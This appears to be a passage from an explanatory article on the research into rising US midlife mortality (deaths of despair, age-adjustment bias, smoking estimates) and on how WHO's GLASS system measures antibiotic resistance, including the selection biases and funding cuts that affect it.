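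CDC reports had highlighted a narrowing gap in life expectancy between Black and white Americans, which looked like good news but partly reflected the rise in white midlife deaths. At ages 45 to 54, the death rate for Black Americans fell from 2.09 times the white rate in 1999 to 1.40 times in 2013. Case and Deaton calculated that the 2013 ratio would have been 1.97 if the white rate had kept falling at its earlier pace. Most of the narrowing at these ages therefore came from the worsening white trend, even though Black death rates had fallen quickly.

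Other researchers had already noticed the increases in suicide and drug poisoning, but as far as Case and Deaton knew, none had realized that these increases were large enough to raise the total death rate for a whole age group.

### Two baselines

Case and Deaton estimated that 96,000 fewer people would have died between 1999 and 2013 if the death rate of white Americans aged 45 to 54 had stayed at its 1998 level. If the rate had continued to fall by 1.8% a year, as it had since 1979, 488,500 fewer would have died. Both totals include Hispanic white people, because the death data from before 1989 do not identify Hispanic origin.

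For the larger total, they made this calculation for each year:

deaths avoided = (observed rate − hypothetical rate) × hypothetical population

The hypothetical population includes people who died in earlier years but would have survived at the lower death rates. Case and Deaton subtracted those who would have died since, and assumed that a tenth of the survivors added in any year would turn 55 and leave the age group each year.

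The white non-Hispanic death rate shows how much the choice of baseline matters, although it does not reproduce the two totals. The rate rose from 381.5 per 100,000 in 1999 to 415.4 in 2013, an increase of 33.9. If it had instead fallen by 1.8% a year, it would have been about 296 in 2013 (381.5 × 0.982¹⁴), about 119 below the actual rate.

The baseline also affects which causes look most important. Poisoning, suicide and liver disease together killed 39.7 people per 100,000 in 1999 and 76.7 in 2013. Against the constant baseline, their increase accounts for more than the entire rise. If the baseline instead assumes that deaths from every cause should have fallen by 1.8% a year, the rate for these three would have dropped to about 31. They then account for about 46 of the 119 deaths per 100,000 above the baseline, or 38%. The other 62% comes from causes whose death rates barely fell, instead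 of dropping by the expected fifth or more.

The constant baseline helps show whether white Americans in midlife became more likely to die, while the falling one better shows whether they missed out on achievable progress. The falling baseline assumes that the past decline in death rates would have continued. This is reasonable because rates kept falling at about that pace in the six comparison countries and among Hispanic Americans, and faster among Black Americans. It is not certain, though, especially since part of the past decline came from improved treatments for heart disease.

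### The age mix within the group

Within days of publication, the statistician Andrew Gelman noticed a problem with the 2015 figures. Case and Deaton had divided all deaths at ages 45 to 54 by the number of people of those ages, without adjusting for age within the group. At these ages, the risk of dying rises by about 8% with each year of life. Gelman calculated that the group's average age rose from 49.1 in 1989 to 49.7 in 2013 as the large baby-boom generation passed through it.

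For example, suppose a group has people of only two ages, and the death rate stays at 300 per 100,000 at the younger age and 600 at the older one. If half the people are at each age, the group's death rate is 450. If the shares move to 45% younger and 55% older, the group's rate becomes 0.45 × 300 + 0.55 × 600, or 465. That is a rise of 3.3%, although the risk at each age has not changed.

Gelman and Auerbach (2015), in *Age-aggregation bias in mortality trends*, measured how much of the increase in the midlife death rate came from changes in the number of people at each age. They held the death rate at every age at its 2013 level and let only the number of people at each age change. This alone produced about half of the increase since 1999 and all of the increase since 2005.

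They then reversed the procedure, letting the death rates change while giving each age from 45 to 54 equal weight. The adjusted rate rose from 1999 to 2005 and then levelled off. Weighting by the actual age mix of 1999 or 2013 made little difference. When they separated the sexes, the rate for women was clearly higher in 2013 than in 1999, especially in the South. The rate for men also rose until 2005, but by 2013 it had fallen almost back to its 1999 level.

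Deaton first replied with death rates for each single year of age. Seven of the ten ages had a higher rate in 2013 than in 1999, and Deaton told the *New York Times* that the overall increase was "not due to failure to age adjust". The figures support only part of that claim. With each age weighted equally, the average increase was 16.2 per 100,000, or about 4%, compared with 33.9, or about 9%, in the original paper. Deaton's own data therefore support Gelman and Auerbach's conclusion that ageing accounted for about half of the rise. Comparing only two years also can't show whether the rate had stopped rising in between.

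In their 2017 paper, Case and Deaton accepted that ageing explained part of the increase. After adjusting for single year of age, they found that mortality rose by 36 per 100,000 for women and 9 per 100,000 for men between 1998 and 2015. They also switched mainly to five-year age groups, which almost eliminates the distortion from ageing. The average age of white non-Hispanic Americans aged 50 to 54 rose by only 0.09 years between 1990 and 2015.

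The contrast with other countries holds because it is much larger than the error. Gelman and Auerbach put the bias at about 5%, whereas a death rate that falls by 2% a year drops by about 25% in fourteen years. Different ageing in the other populations could also have skewed the comparison, but Case and Deaton's 2017 paper adjusted all six countries for age in the same way, and the death rate in each still fell by an average of 2% a year from 1990 to 2015. The evidence for a stall in American progress is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a continuous rise, particularly among men.

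Some commenters on Gelman's blog suspected another statistical error, because the United States adopted ICD-10 in 1999, just as the rise began. New codes can move deaths from one cause to another but cannot change the total. Case and Deaton's comparison of causes also begins in 1999, so it uses ICD-10 throughout.

In *Two cheers for a small giant?* (2016), Minton, Green and colleagues plotted more than 40,000 death rates by single year of age, calendar year, sex and ethnic group. Among white Americans, the largest proportional increases appeared to be for people in their twenties and thirties. Case and Deaton had found that deaths from poisoning, suicide and liver disease were growing at similar rates in every five-year age group from 30 to 64. The 45-to-54 group stood out because these deaths were numerous enough to reverse its overall mortality trend.

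### The case for despair

The 2015 paper established what people had died of but did little to explain why. In 2017 Case and Deaton proposed an explanation they called "preliminary but plausible". They grouped deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide as "deaths of despair" and attributed them to disadvantages that build up over a lifetime. On this account, white Americans without a college degree entered a worsening labour market. Worse jobs made stable marriages less likely, and family trouble, pain and poor health followed. Some people then turned to drugs or alcohol, or killed themselves.

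They supported this by comparing people born in different years. Among white non-Hispanic Americans without a bachelor's degree, death rates from these causes rose faster with age in each generation born after 1945 than in the one before. Reports of sciatic pain showed a similar pattern. One would expect this if the conditions people met early in adult life had been getting steadily worse. However, a growing supply of dangerous drugs could produce much the same pattern for overdoses, because each later generation would encounter the drugs at a younger age.

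Case and Deaton concluded that current income leaves more unexplained than it explains, so they looked at people's prospects over a whole life. Falling income fits the deaths of white non-Hispanic Americans aged 50 to 54 well, since that group's household income and mortality changed direction at about the same time. But Black and Hispanic incomes had done no better, and death rates in those groups fell. Income trends also differed greatly between European countries after the 2008 financial crisis, without matching differences in mortality.

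If their account is right, even successful economic policies would take many years to bring deaths down. They thought prescription opioids had made the epidemic much worse and that controlling them would help, but they did not consider the drugs its fundamental cause.

### Drug supply and heart disease

Other researchers give the drugs a larger role. *Deaths of despair in England, 2014–2022* (2026) describes a "supply-side hypothesis" that the availability and strength of intoxicants matter more than hopelessness. *Mediating role of psychological distress and alcohol use in socioeconomic disparities* (2025) lists cheaper alcohol among the other possible causes. Ruhm, who corrected the opioid counts for missing drug names, has questioned whether the phrase "deaths of despair" is useful, because it strongly implies a cause.

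Much of the disagreement is about whether deaths from suicide, poisoning and liver disease should be grouped together. Case and Deaton found that suicide and poisoning rose in parallel in all four regions, with about two extra poisoning deaths for each extra suicide. More opioids would not obviously cause more deaths from liver disease, or more suicides by other methods. But poisoning alone accounts for 60% of the combined increase from 1999 to 2013. Case and Deaton also acknowledged in 2015 that their data could not establish whether pain or opioid use increased first.

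Recent overdose figures suggest a larger role for drug supply and treatment. The age-adjusted overdose death rate fell by 26% between 2023 and 2024, which is hard to explain by a cause that takes decades to build up and decades to reverse. But naloxone can prevent a death without relieving the person's despair, so a rapid fall in deaths doesn't prove that despair was unimportant earlier.

Neither explanation accounts for the lack of progress against other diseases. The Commonwealth Fund's *Mortality Trends Among Working-Age Whites* (2016) compared death rates in 2014 with those expected if rates had fallen by 1.8% a year. White Americans had higher rates than expected at every age from 19 to 65. In midlife the excess was more than 100 per 100,000, and in seven southern states it was more than 200. Deaths from heart disease fell rapidly until 1998 and then levelled off, which contributed as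 much to the midlife excess as the rise in drug overdoses did.

Case and Deaton agreed that heart disease mattered. In their 2017 paper, they repeated a point made by the health economists Ellen Meara and Jonathan Skinner in a commentary on their first paper, that deaths of despair would not have reversed the overall trend if other causes had continued to decline as before. The rates already given support this. If all causes except poisoning, suicide and liver disease had fallen by 1.8% a year, the total rate would have dropped from 381.5 in 1999 to about 342 in 2013, despite the increase in those three.

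Deaths from heart disease can develop separately from deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide, as they did in Nevada and Utah. Two-thirds of Utah's people are Mormons, whose church forbids alcohol and tobacco. In 2014, heart disease killed 59 per 100,000 white non-Hispanic people aged 45 to 54 in Utah, half the rate in Nevada. Yet both states were among the ten with the highest death rates from drugs, alcohol and suicide, at 99 in Utah and 117 in Nevada.

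Patterns of obesity don't match the stalled decline in heart disease deaths well, though obesity is an obvious candidate for the cause. Obesity was rising faster among Black Americans than among white Americans, yet Black deaths from heart disease fell by 2.7% a year at ages 50 to 54. Britain had nearly as much obesity as white America, and its heart disease deaths fell even faster. Some deaths that began with diabetes may also have been counted under heart disease, because the choice of underlying cause can be somewhat arbitrary when a death certificate lists both.

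The problem continued after the period that Case and Deaton studied. Boston University's *Cardiovascular Disease and Diabetes Are Driving the Increase in US Excess Mortality* (2025) reports an estimate that 525,000 more American adults died in 2023 than would have died if pre-2010 trends had continued. More than 90% of these excess deaths were among adults without a bachelor's degree, and cardiovascular disease accounted for a large part of the excess. *The "Double Jeopardy" of Midlife and Old Age Mortality Trends* (Abrams, Mehta and Myrskyla, 2023) found that mortality trends at ages 65 and over held back life expectancy after 2010 more than trends at working ages did.

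### The estimate for smoking

In July 2026, *Smoking, education level and excess premature deaths in the USA* (Tang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributed most of the problem to cigarettes. The study examined deaths among white non-Hispanic Americans aged 30 to 79 from 1992 to 2019, comparing people with up to 11 years of education, 12 years, and 13 or more. For men in the least educated group, the risk of dying between the ages of 30 and 79 rose from 65% to 79%. For men in the most educated group, it fell from 44% to 34%. The gap between the same two groups of women widened even more, from 13 to 42 percentage points.

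Tang and colleagues estimated how many people in the two less educated groups would have died if each group's death rate had changed from its 1992–1993 level by the same percentage each year as the most educated group's. Actual deaths exceeded this estimate by 3.2 million, and the researchers attributed 63% of the excess to smoking.

Death certificates do not record how much a person smoked over a lifetime, so they used lung cancer deaths as an index. The method, which Richard Peto and colleagues published in 1992, relies on the fact that smoking causes most lung cancer. It works as follows, for people of a given age and sex:

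smoking index = (group's lung cancer death rate − nonsmokers' rate) ÷ (smokers' rate − nonsmokers' rate)

extra risk from smoking = index × (relative risk for smokers − 1) ÷ 2

share of deaths due to smoking = extra risk ÷ (1 + extra risk)

The nonsmokers' and smokers' rates come from an American study of 1.2 million people in the 1980s. In an invented example, lung cancer death rates per 100,000 are 10 for nonsmokers, 210 for smokers and 110 for the group of interest. The index is then (110 − 10) ÷ (210 − 10), or 0.5, as though half the group had smoked like the smokers in the 1980s study.

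The other two equations apply the index to a different disease. Men aged 55 to 64 who smoke are three times as likely to die of coronary heart disease as men who never smoked, which is an extra risk of 2. With an index of 0.5, the extra risk used in the calculation is 0.5 × 2 ÷ 2, or 0.5, and the share of deaths due to smoking is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one-third. Dividing by two is a deliberately cautious allowance for other differences between smokers and people who never smoked, such as smokers drinking more. Tang and colleagues call it arbitrary, but cite earlier tests in which reductions of 0% to 60% made little difference.

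The index reflects how long and how heavily people smoked, which a survey of current smokers would miss. It could mislead if lung cancer had become more common in the less educated group for reasons other than smoking. The supplement to the study's earlier preprint, *Smoking, opioids and stagnation of survival among US Whites of low education*, reports that among men who had never smoked, the lung cancer death rate was 10.9 per 100,000 in the least educated group and 5.1 in the most educated. This twofold difference is very small compared with the rate of 213 per 100,000 among current smokers with the least education, so it would barely change the index.

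A more serious difficulty is that the least educated group shrank by 68% among men and 75% among women between 1992 and 2024. As finishing high school became normal, those who did not finish may increasingly have been people who already had worse health or harder lives. Case and Deaton warned in 2017 against focusing on this group for that reason. Tang and colleagues argue that changes within the groups make their estimate conservative, because less educated people who survive to old age are unusually healthy. Even if they are right about survivors, each new generation of non-finishers may have started out less healthy than the last. Still, about 1.9 million of the 3.2 million excess deaths were among people with 12 years of education, whose numbers changed much less.

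Tang and colleagues were also puzzled to find that lung cancer deaths rose among the least educated men even though fewer of them smoked. The long delay between smoking and cancer might explain this, as might the group's shrinking size or poorer access to treatment.

### Why smoking and despair can both look dominant

Much of the difference between Tang and colleagues' findings and Case and Deaton's comes from the ages studied and the baseline used. Tang and colleagues counted 1.9 million of their excess deaths at ages 65 to 79, where smoking accounted for 71% and opioids for almost none. At ages 30 to 64, smoking accounted for 50%, opioids for 6%, cirrhosis for 2%, and suicide, accidents and violence for 10%. Between 2010 and 2019, smoking accounted for 45% at these younger ages and opioids for 8%.

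The paper's abstract and main text give different figures for opioids' share of excess deaths. The abstract gives 3% for ages 30 to 64, whereas the main text gives 6% for those ages and 3% for ages 30 to 79. The main text's figures are consistent with the totals. Six percent of the 1.3 million excess deaths at ages 30 to 64 is 78,000, and 0.1% of the 1.9 million at ages 65 to 79 is about 2,000. Together they make up 2.5% of the 3.2 million excess deaths, which rounds to 3%.

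The abstract's figure may be left over from a comparison between two periods. In the preprint, opioids accounted for 4% of excess deaths at ages 30 to 64 from 1989 to 2009 and 9% from 2010 to 2019, and both numbers match its table by sex and education.

The share for opioids also looks small because Tang and colleagues set a baseline in which deaths from each cause change by the same proportion in all education groups. If opioid deaths rose from 2 to 10 per 100,000 among people with more education and from 5 to 30 among people with less, the baseline for the less educated would also multiply by five, from 5 to 25. Only 5 of their 30 deaths would count as excess, although their rate had risen by 25. Opioid deaths did rise at all levels of education, so the baseline includes much of that increase.

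The effect on smoking is the opposite. Among people with 12 years of education, the death rate from smoking fell between 1992 and 2019, but more slowly than among people with more education. The method counts the difference as excess deaths. The 63% is therefore an estimate of how much of the growing gap between education groups smoking explains. It is not the share of a rise in deaths that smoking caused, and it cannot be compared directly with Case and Deaton's figures for poisoning and suicide.

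| Estimate | People and period | Baseline | Deaths above baseline | Main causes identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case and Deaton, constant rate | White Americans aged 45–54, 1999–2013 | Death rate of 1998 | 96,000 | Poisoning, suicide, liver disease |
| Case and Deaton, falling rate | White Americans aged 45–54, 1999–2013 | Decline of 1.8% a year | 488,500 | Total not divided by cause |
| Tang and colleagues | White non-Hispanic Americans aged 30–79 with up to 12 years of education, 1992–2019 | Same yearly change as people with more education | 3.2 million | Smoking (63%) |
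| Boston University | American adults, 2023 | Trends from before 2010 | 525,000 | Largely cardiovascular disease |

A small change in the starting year can greatly alter the total. The preprint, which began in 1989, reported 5.3 million excess deaths, 58% of them due to smoking. The published study began in 1992 because death certificates before then had noticeable gaps in the education data. Those gaps may have made the early death rates of less educated people look too low, which would have exaggerated the later rise. The share due to smoking changed far less than the total, so it is probably the more reliable result.

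Tang and colleagues write that the debate over deaths of despair "surprisingly ignored the role of smoking", which is a little unfair. Case and Deaton's 2017 paper partly attributed the slower progress against cancer to smoking, and noted that lung cancer deaths had risen among white women in their late forties. The Commonwealth Fund considered smoking in 2016 and thought it was probably not driving the overall gap. The new study adds most by estimating smoking's effect on heart disease and other illnesses separately for each education group, which neither of them had done.

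*Explaining the Widening Divides in US Midlife Mortality* (Foote, Meara and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support by comparing counties and states instead of using lung cancer as an index. Two of its authors, Meara and Skinner, had written the 2015 commentary on Case and Deaton. Between 1992 and 2019, the death rate of people without a college degree fell from 521 to 385 per 100,000 in New York but rose from 393 to 472 in Montana. *Smoking Patterns and the Widening US Mortality Gap* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that smoking was the strongest predictor of how county death rates changed. A county whose smoking rate among people without degrees was one standard deviation higher had 53 more deaths per 100,000.

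One of the researchers explained in the Harvard Gazette's *How smoking divides America* (2026) that the gap by education and place remained large even after they removed deaths of despair. In richer places such as New England, drug deaths had offset large declines in deaths from other causes. Comparing counties gives weaker evidence than comparing smokers with nonsmokers, because counties where more people smoke also differ in income, medical care and much else.

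Smoking and despair may also be part of the same explanation. Tang and colleagues describe smoking as an addiction influenced by economic and social despair. Someone with poor prospects might smoke for thirty years and die of a heart attack, and that death would be attributed to smoking in one study but not counted among the deaths of despair in another. The distinction still matters for policy because programmes that help people quit could save lives without first improving the labour market. Stopping by the age of 40 avoids about 90% of the risk of continuing to smoke.

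### Groups outside the first comparison

Case and Deaton reported in 2015 that the midlife reversal was "confined to white non-Hispanics". Their American comparison covered only white, Black and Hispanic people and left out Native Americans, who were faring worse. *The U.S. Health Care System on the Eve of the Covid-19 Epidemic* (2020) cites research finding a 34% increase in Native American midlife mortality since 2000, the largest of any group. By then their death rate was 59% higher than that of white non-Hispanic Americans. The real gap was probably wider, because death certificates often misclassify Native Americans as another race.

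The midlife death rate among Black Americans began to rise in 2014, the year after Case and Deaton's original data ended. The same 2020 summary puts the increase in their fatal overdoses since 2010 at 172%. *Qualitative evidence for the determinants of deaths of despair* (2026), a research review, reports that deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide are now more common among Black than white Americans, and most common among Native Americans and Alaska Natives.

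These findings weaken any explanation that depends on something specific to white Americans, such as the loss of a former advantage. They fit better with a spreading drug supply, or with hardship that affects several groups at different times. Tang and colleagues studied only white Americans and plan to examine Black and Hispanic Americans next. They note that the relative risk from smoking may be different in those groups.

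### Agreement on the rise, disagreement on the cause

Case and Deaton needed death records, population counts and a comparison with other countries to detect the stall in progress in reducing midlife deaths, but they did not need to know why people were dying. Nor did Gelman and Auerbach, who could check the result within weeks because they had access to the same records. The main contrast with other countries remained after their correction.

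To explain the deaths, researchers need to know who was exposed to a suspected cause, how much and when. American death records contain very little of this information. They don't include a person's full history of jobs, prescriptions and smoking, so researchers use education as a proxy for prospects, lung cancer for smoking, and county averages for individual habits. Americans with less education tend to smoke more and earn less, and for a long time were less likely to have health insurance, so it is hard to separate the effects of these factors.

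Future mortality data may provide a better test. Foote and colleagues predict that differences in mortality will narrow among younger generations if smoking is the main cause. If the differences persist, smoking was probably a proxy for something else.

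## How laboratories and WHO track resistant infections

Death certificates, the starting point for research on midlife deaths, rarely mention antibiotic resistance, so tracking it has to start in the laboratory. The World Health Organization (WHO) combines laboratory results from about a hundred countries. Its best-known figure is that one in six bacterial infections resisted antibiotics in 2023. Like any such figure, it depends heavily on which patients doctors choose to test.

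### From a fever to a percentage

When a patient arrives at a hospital with a high fever and a doctor suspects a bloodstream infection, a nurse ideally takes blood before giving any antibiotic. The laboratory keeps the blood warm in a bottle of nutrients to see whether bacteria grow. If they do, a technician separates out a single strain, called an isolate, and identifies it.

The technician then tests the isolate against several antibiotics. A common method is to spread the bacteria on a plate, lay paper discs soaked in the drugs on top, and measure the clear ring around each disc where the bacteria failed to grow. If the ring is narrower than a published cut-off, the isolate counts as resistant to that drug. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance*, a 2026 review, reports that 68% of laboratories follow the European standard for cut-offs and 32% the American one, which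 limits comparison between them.

Before adding up the results, someone has to remove duplicates, because doctors keep testing patients who fail to recover. If ten patients have infections and the only one with a resistant strain gives three specimens, the raw results show resistance in 3 of 12 isolates, or 25%, when the true share of patients is 10%. A national office then combines the results from its laboratories and works out a percentage for each type of infection, bacterium and antibiotic:

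resistance percentage = resistant isolates ÷ isolates tested × 100

South Korea has one of the more thorough versions of this system. *Antimicrobial Resistance of Major Clinical Pathogens Isolated from General Hospitals* describes how ten general hospitals collect every eligible isolate, leave out duplicates and add clinical information about the patient. Seven specialist centres, each handling particular bacteria, then test the isolates, so differences between hospital laboratories do not affect the results.

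### What GLASS asks of countries

WHO's member states adopted a global plan against antimicrobial resistance in 2015. They then asked WHO for a surveillance system, according to *World Health Organization African Region national heads of units of diagnostics*, a record of two meetings of laboratory officials. WHO launched the Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS) the same year, and in 2020 extended it to track how much of each antibiotic countries use.

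Through its surveillance system, GLASS, WHO asks countries for test results on eight common bacteria that cause bloodstream, urinary and gastrointestinal infections and gonorrhoea. The results cover 22 antibiotics and 93 combinations of infection, bacterium and drug. WHO also asks for details such as the patient's age and sex and whether the infection began in hospital. It recommends that each country have a national reference laboratory, arrange outside checks on the quality of its laboratories' work, and use international testing standards.

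WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) records that 25 countries reported resistance data for 2016 and 104 did for 2023. Those 104, which include three territories, hold over 70% of the world's population. Only 48 of them had all the recommended parts of a surveillance system, and WHO's score for the completeness of countries' data averaged 53.8%.

Independent research does not fill the gaps well either. *Progress on implementing the WHO-GLASS recommendations on priority pathogen-antibiotic sensitivity testing* reviewed 147 African studies published from 2016 to 2023. All but five covered only one of the specimen types that GLASS recommends, and 94% were cross-sectional, so they are poor evidence of whether resistance was rising.

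### What "one in six" means

WHO published the report in October 2025. The epidemiologist Knight explains in *WHO's 2025 GLASS Report* that the report draws on more than 23 million laboratory-confirmed infections, which countries reported for 2016 to 2023. The table gives WHO's adjusted estimates for 2023.

| WHO region | Countries reporting | Median resistance |
|---|---|---|
| South-East Asia | 10 of 11 | 31.1% |
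| Eastern Mediterranean | 16 of 21 | 30.0% |
| Africa | 27 of 47 | 19.6% |
| Americas | 7 of 35 | 14.7% |
| Europe | 31 of 53 | 10.2% |
| Western Pacific | 10 of 27 | 9.1% |
| World | 101, plus three territories | 17.2% |

The global figure is the median of 93 percentages. WHO's statisticians estimated resistance for each combination and took the middle estimate, so a rare combination counts as much as a common one. *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a WHO press release published by PAHO, its regional office for the Americas, incorrectly describes the figure as the share of infections that were resistant.

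Median resistance can be misleading when resistance varies widely between drugs, as it does for gonorrhoea. WHO gives the median for gonorrhoea as 1 in 125, although 75% of infections resisted the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. The median is low because four of the six drugs in the calculation had resistance below 1%. Resistance to the remaining drug, azithromycin, was 12.6%. A doctor who took "1 in 125" to mean that almost any antibiotic would work could easily choose the wrong one.

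The report's claim about trends also needs some unpacking. WHO found that resistance rose in over 40% of the combinations it followed from 2018 to 2023, by 5% to 15% a year. But WHO followed only 16 of the 93 combinations over time. The report's summary lists seven clear increases, which would be 44% of 16:

- Resistance to imipenem, a drug for severe infections, rose in *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and *E. coli*, in both blood and urine infections.
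- Imipenem resistance also rose in *Acinetobacter* bloodstream infections.
- Resistance to ciprofloxacin rose in *Salmonella*, in both bloodstream and gut infections.

The yearly increases of 5% to 15% are percentages of the previous year's resistance rate, not percentage points. Imipenem resistance in *Klebsiella* bloodstream infections grew by 15.3% a year and reached 16.7% in 2023, which implies about 8% in 2018. In *E. coli* bloodstream infections, it grew by 12.5% a year but reached only 2.4%. *E. coli* resistance to third-generation cephalosporins, an older group of drugs, was far more common, at 44.8%, and stable.

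### How 10% resistance becomes 36%

In a hypothetical district with 1,000 bacterial infections, 100 are resistant. Doctors there treat most patients without a test and send a specimen mainly when the first antibiotic fails. As a result, the laboratory cultures 10% of the 900 non-resistant infections and 50% of the 100 resistant ones. It finds 90 non-resistant and 50 resistant infections and reports resistance of 50 ÷ 140, or 36%, when the true rate is 10%.

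The laboratory has made no mistake in any of its tests. The error comes from the difference between the two rates of culturing:

reported odds of resistance = true odds × (share of resistant infections cultured ÷ share of treatable infections cultured)

Here the true odds are 100 to 900, or 0.11, and the ratio of the two shares is 5. Multiplying them gives reported odds of 0.56, or a proportion of 36%. The next table applies other culturing rates to the same 1,000 infections.

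| Infections cultured | Treatable | Resistant | Reported resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of treatable, 50% of resistant | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| 20% of treatable, 100% of resistant | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 30% of treatable, 50% of resistant | 270 | 50 | 16% |
| 14% of both | 126 | 14 | 10% |

Doubling the number of tests does not make the reported percentage of resistant infections more accurate if doctors still choose patients in the same way. Testing more of the treatable infections does, but the percentage then falls from 36% to 16% although nothing has changed among the patients, and a health minister could easily mistake the fall for a success. The laboratory also misses half of the resistant infections, so it undercounts the cases while overstating the percentage.

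A hospital in Rwanda shows how strong this selection can be. *The prevalence and clinical context of antimicrobial resistance amongst medical inpatients* linked laboratory results to patients' records and found that 98% of the patients had taken antibiotics before giving a specimen, for a median of three days. Two-thirds had received ceftriaxone, a third-generation cephalosporin. Patients whose infections responded to the drug either recovered before a doctor ordered a culture or had too few living bacteria left to grow in the laboratory.

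Earlier treatment can distort the result even when doctors test everybody. If the laboratory in the example cultured all 1,000 infections, but antibiotics had left bacteria able to grow in only a fifth of the treatable ones, it would find 180 treatable and 100 resistant infections. The measured share of resistant infections would again be 36%.

Selection can also make the reported percentage too low, if the patients most likely to carry resistant bacteria cannot afford a test or live far from a hospital. But WHO considers overestimation the usual risk in countries with little surveillance, because their data often come from a few large specialist hospitals, where patients are sicker and may already have had several failed treatments.

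### What the adjustment can repair

Among 95 countries, those that reported fewer test results per person tended to report more resistance in bloodstream infections (correlation −0.74). Selective testing would produce this pattern, and WHO's statisticians tried to remove its effect. Their model includes patients' age and sex, which helps when one country tests mostly old men and another mostly young women. It also includes surveillance coverage, the number of test results per million people. The model uses the relation between coverage and resistance to predict what a country would report with higher coverage.

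Coverage is only a rough guide to selection, however. The first and last rows of the culturing table have the same coverage, 140 results from 1,000 infections, but the reported resistance is 36% in one and 10% in the other. A correction that uses only coverage would treat them alike. A laboratory also cannot work out the two rates of culturing from its own records, because nobody knows how many of the untested infections were resistant.

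The model could also overcorrect. Countries with weak health systems may test little and have more resistance, for instance because hospitals control infection poorly. WHO found a correlation of −0.77 between resistance and an index of access to essential health services, nearly the same as for coverage. If a country with few laboratories correctly reports 30% resistance, a model that treats the difference from better-equipped countries as a result of selective testing will move that figure closer to theirs.

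WHO acknowledges that real differences and biased sampling may both explain the pattern. Its reviewers also checked published studies, but these often reported even higher resistance, probably because researchers also work mainly in large specialist hospitals. Knight praises the attempt to model the bias but asks whether the pattern across countries is reliable when routine testing favours patients whose treatment is failing.

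The trends are easier to defend. Knight argues that as countries test more widely, they should pick up more of the mild and treatable infections, which would push reported resistance down. A rise despite this is probably real. In the example district, if true resistance doubled to 200 of 1,000 infections while the share of treatable infections cultured rose from 10% to 30%, the laboratory would find 240 treatable and 100 resistant infections. Reported resistance would fall from 36% to 29% although true resistance had doubled.

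The number of bloodstream infections with test results per million people rose by a median of 20% a year between 2016 and 2023. If the added results came mainly from large specialist hospitals, or if the pandemic changed which patients sought care, the recorded rise in resistance may not reflect a real increase. But recorded imipenem resistance in *Klebsiella* roughly doubled in five years, and selection bias would have had to become much stronger to produce that on its own.

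### Places that report nothing

A district without a laboratory has no resistance percentage, so the national figure covers only districts with laboratories. Suppose two districts have 1,000 infections each. One tests a fair sample and finds 10% resistance. The other has 40% resistance and no laboratory. The country reports 10%, although the true figure across both districts is 25%. Missing laboratories can therefore lead to underestimates of resistance. Selective testing leads to overestimates, and the two errors may partly cancel out without anyone noticing.

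According to PAHO, 48% of countries reported nothing to GLASS for 2023. A lack of laboratories does not always explain the gap. The Americas had the lowest participation, but countries there also have their own regional network, which PAHO coordinates. Sub-Saharan Africa has too few laboratories that test for bacteria. In a study of 14 countries there that WHO cites, only 1.3% of clinical laboratories were assigned to do this testing, and 18% of those had access to automated resistance testing, or about one clinical laboratory in 430 overall.

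More recent figures suggest the shortage persists. In a 2026 survey of 183 countries, 36% said they had a national reference laboratory equipped to test the selected bacteria and fungi, according to WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). Just over half said they had systems to monitor antibiotic use and resistance.

The same shortage affects treatment. Doctors without test results have to guess which drug will work, and many choose a powerful one to be safe. Heavy use of these drugs promotes more resistance in the places least able to measure it.

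### Starting with patients

The most direct way to fix the sampling is to select patients by a case definition, such as adults admitted with suspected sepsis, before taking any specimens. Investigators then take a specimen from every patient who meets the definition, before treatment if possible, and record negative cultures and each patient's outcome. This lets them count all the patients they started with, which they cannot do from a collection of isolates.

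This approach does not need very large numbers. If investigators tested a random 140 of the 1,000 infections, they would expect to find about 14 resistant ones, and chance would usually keep their estimate between 5% and 15%. The laboratory in the example also had 140 results, but allowing for chance puts its 36% estimate between about 28% and 44%, a range that excludes the true figure of 10%. More results of the same kind would only narrow the range around the wrong answer, and this also applies to WHO's 23 million infections.

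Cultures need funding even when they may not change a patient's treatment, and doctors can't withhold antibiotics from a patient with sepsis while they wait for supplies. At the Rwandan hospital, even blood culture bottles were not reliably available. Linking the records there revealed the bias but could not remove it, because only 2% of the patients had not yet taken antibiotics. South Korea's system also adds clinical information, but it starts with isolates, so it misses anyone whose doctor never ordered a test.

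WHO now recommends that countries report data for each patient from every level of the health system and include infections caught outside hospital. A less ambitious approach is to improve existing laboratories. The Fleming Fund's *Multi-country technical assistance approach for strengthening AMR Surveillance in LMICs* (2026) describes staff training and external quality checks for laboratories in Africa and Asia, and a project to gather data on resistance and antibiotic use in parts of Asia.

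### Funding and membership since 2025

The Fleming Fund was one of the main funders of this work. The British government launched it in 2015 with £265 million to help poorer countries produce and share data on resistance, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The fund supported surveillance in more than 30 countries and contributed to GLASS, according to its *WHO launches the Global Antibiotic Resistance Surveillance (GLASS) Report 2025*.

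The Fleming Fund has now closed. In *Fleming Fund*, an answer to Parliament, health minister Merron (2025) said it would end by March 2026 because Britain was cutting foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. The minister promised that Britain would withdraw responsibly and discuss with each country how the work might continue.

Whether laboratories can keep tracking resistant infections will depend partly on cheap items that they use up every day. In a study of seven countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan and Vietnam, the Fleming Fund identified the cost of consumables and testing chemicals as an obstacle to continuing this work. It recommended that governments pay for bacterial testing as part of ordinary care, since the same test helps the patient and produces the data. That seems sensible, because hospitals have their own reasons to keep a service that their doctors use.

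The United States has also left WHO, a year after giving notice in January 2025. *Funding Cuts Push Global Health Partnerships Toward Local Ownership* (Grossi, 2026) reports that a speaker at an infectious disease conference listed the exit alongside the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development and budget cuts in France and Germany. It is not yet clear how much of this will affect GLASS. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) describes budget cuts and uncertain leadership at the UN bodies responsible for addressing resistance. A draft agreement for ministers due to meet in Abuja on 6–8 December 2026 asks governments to strengthen surveillance and report to WHO routinely.

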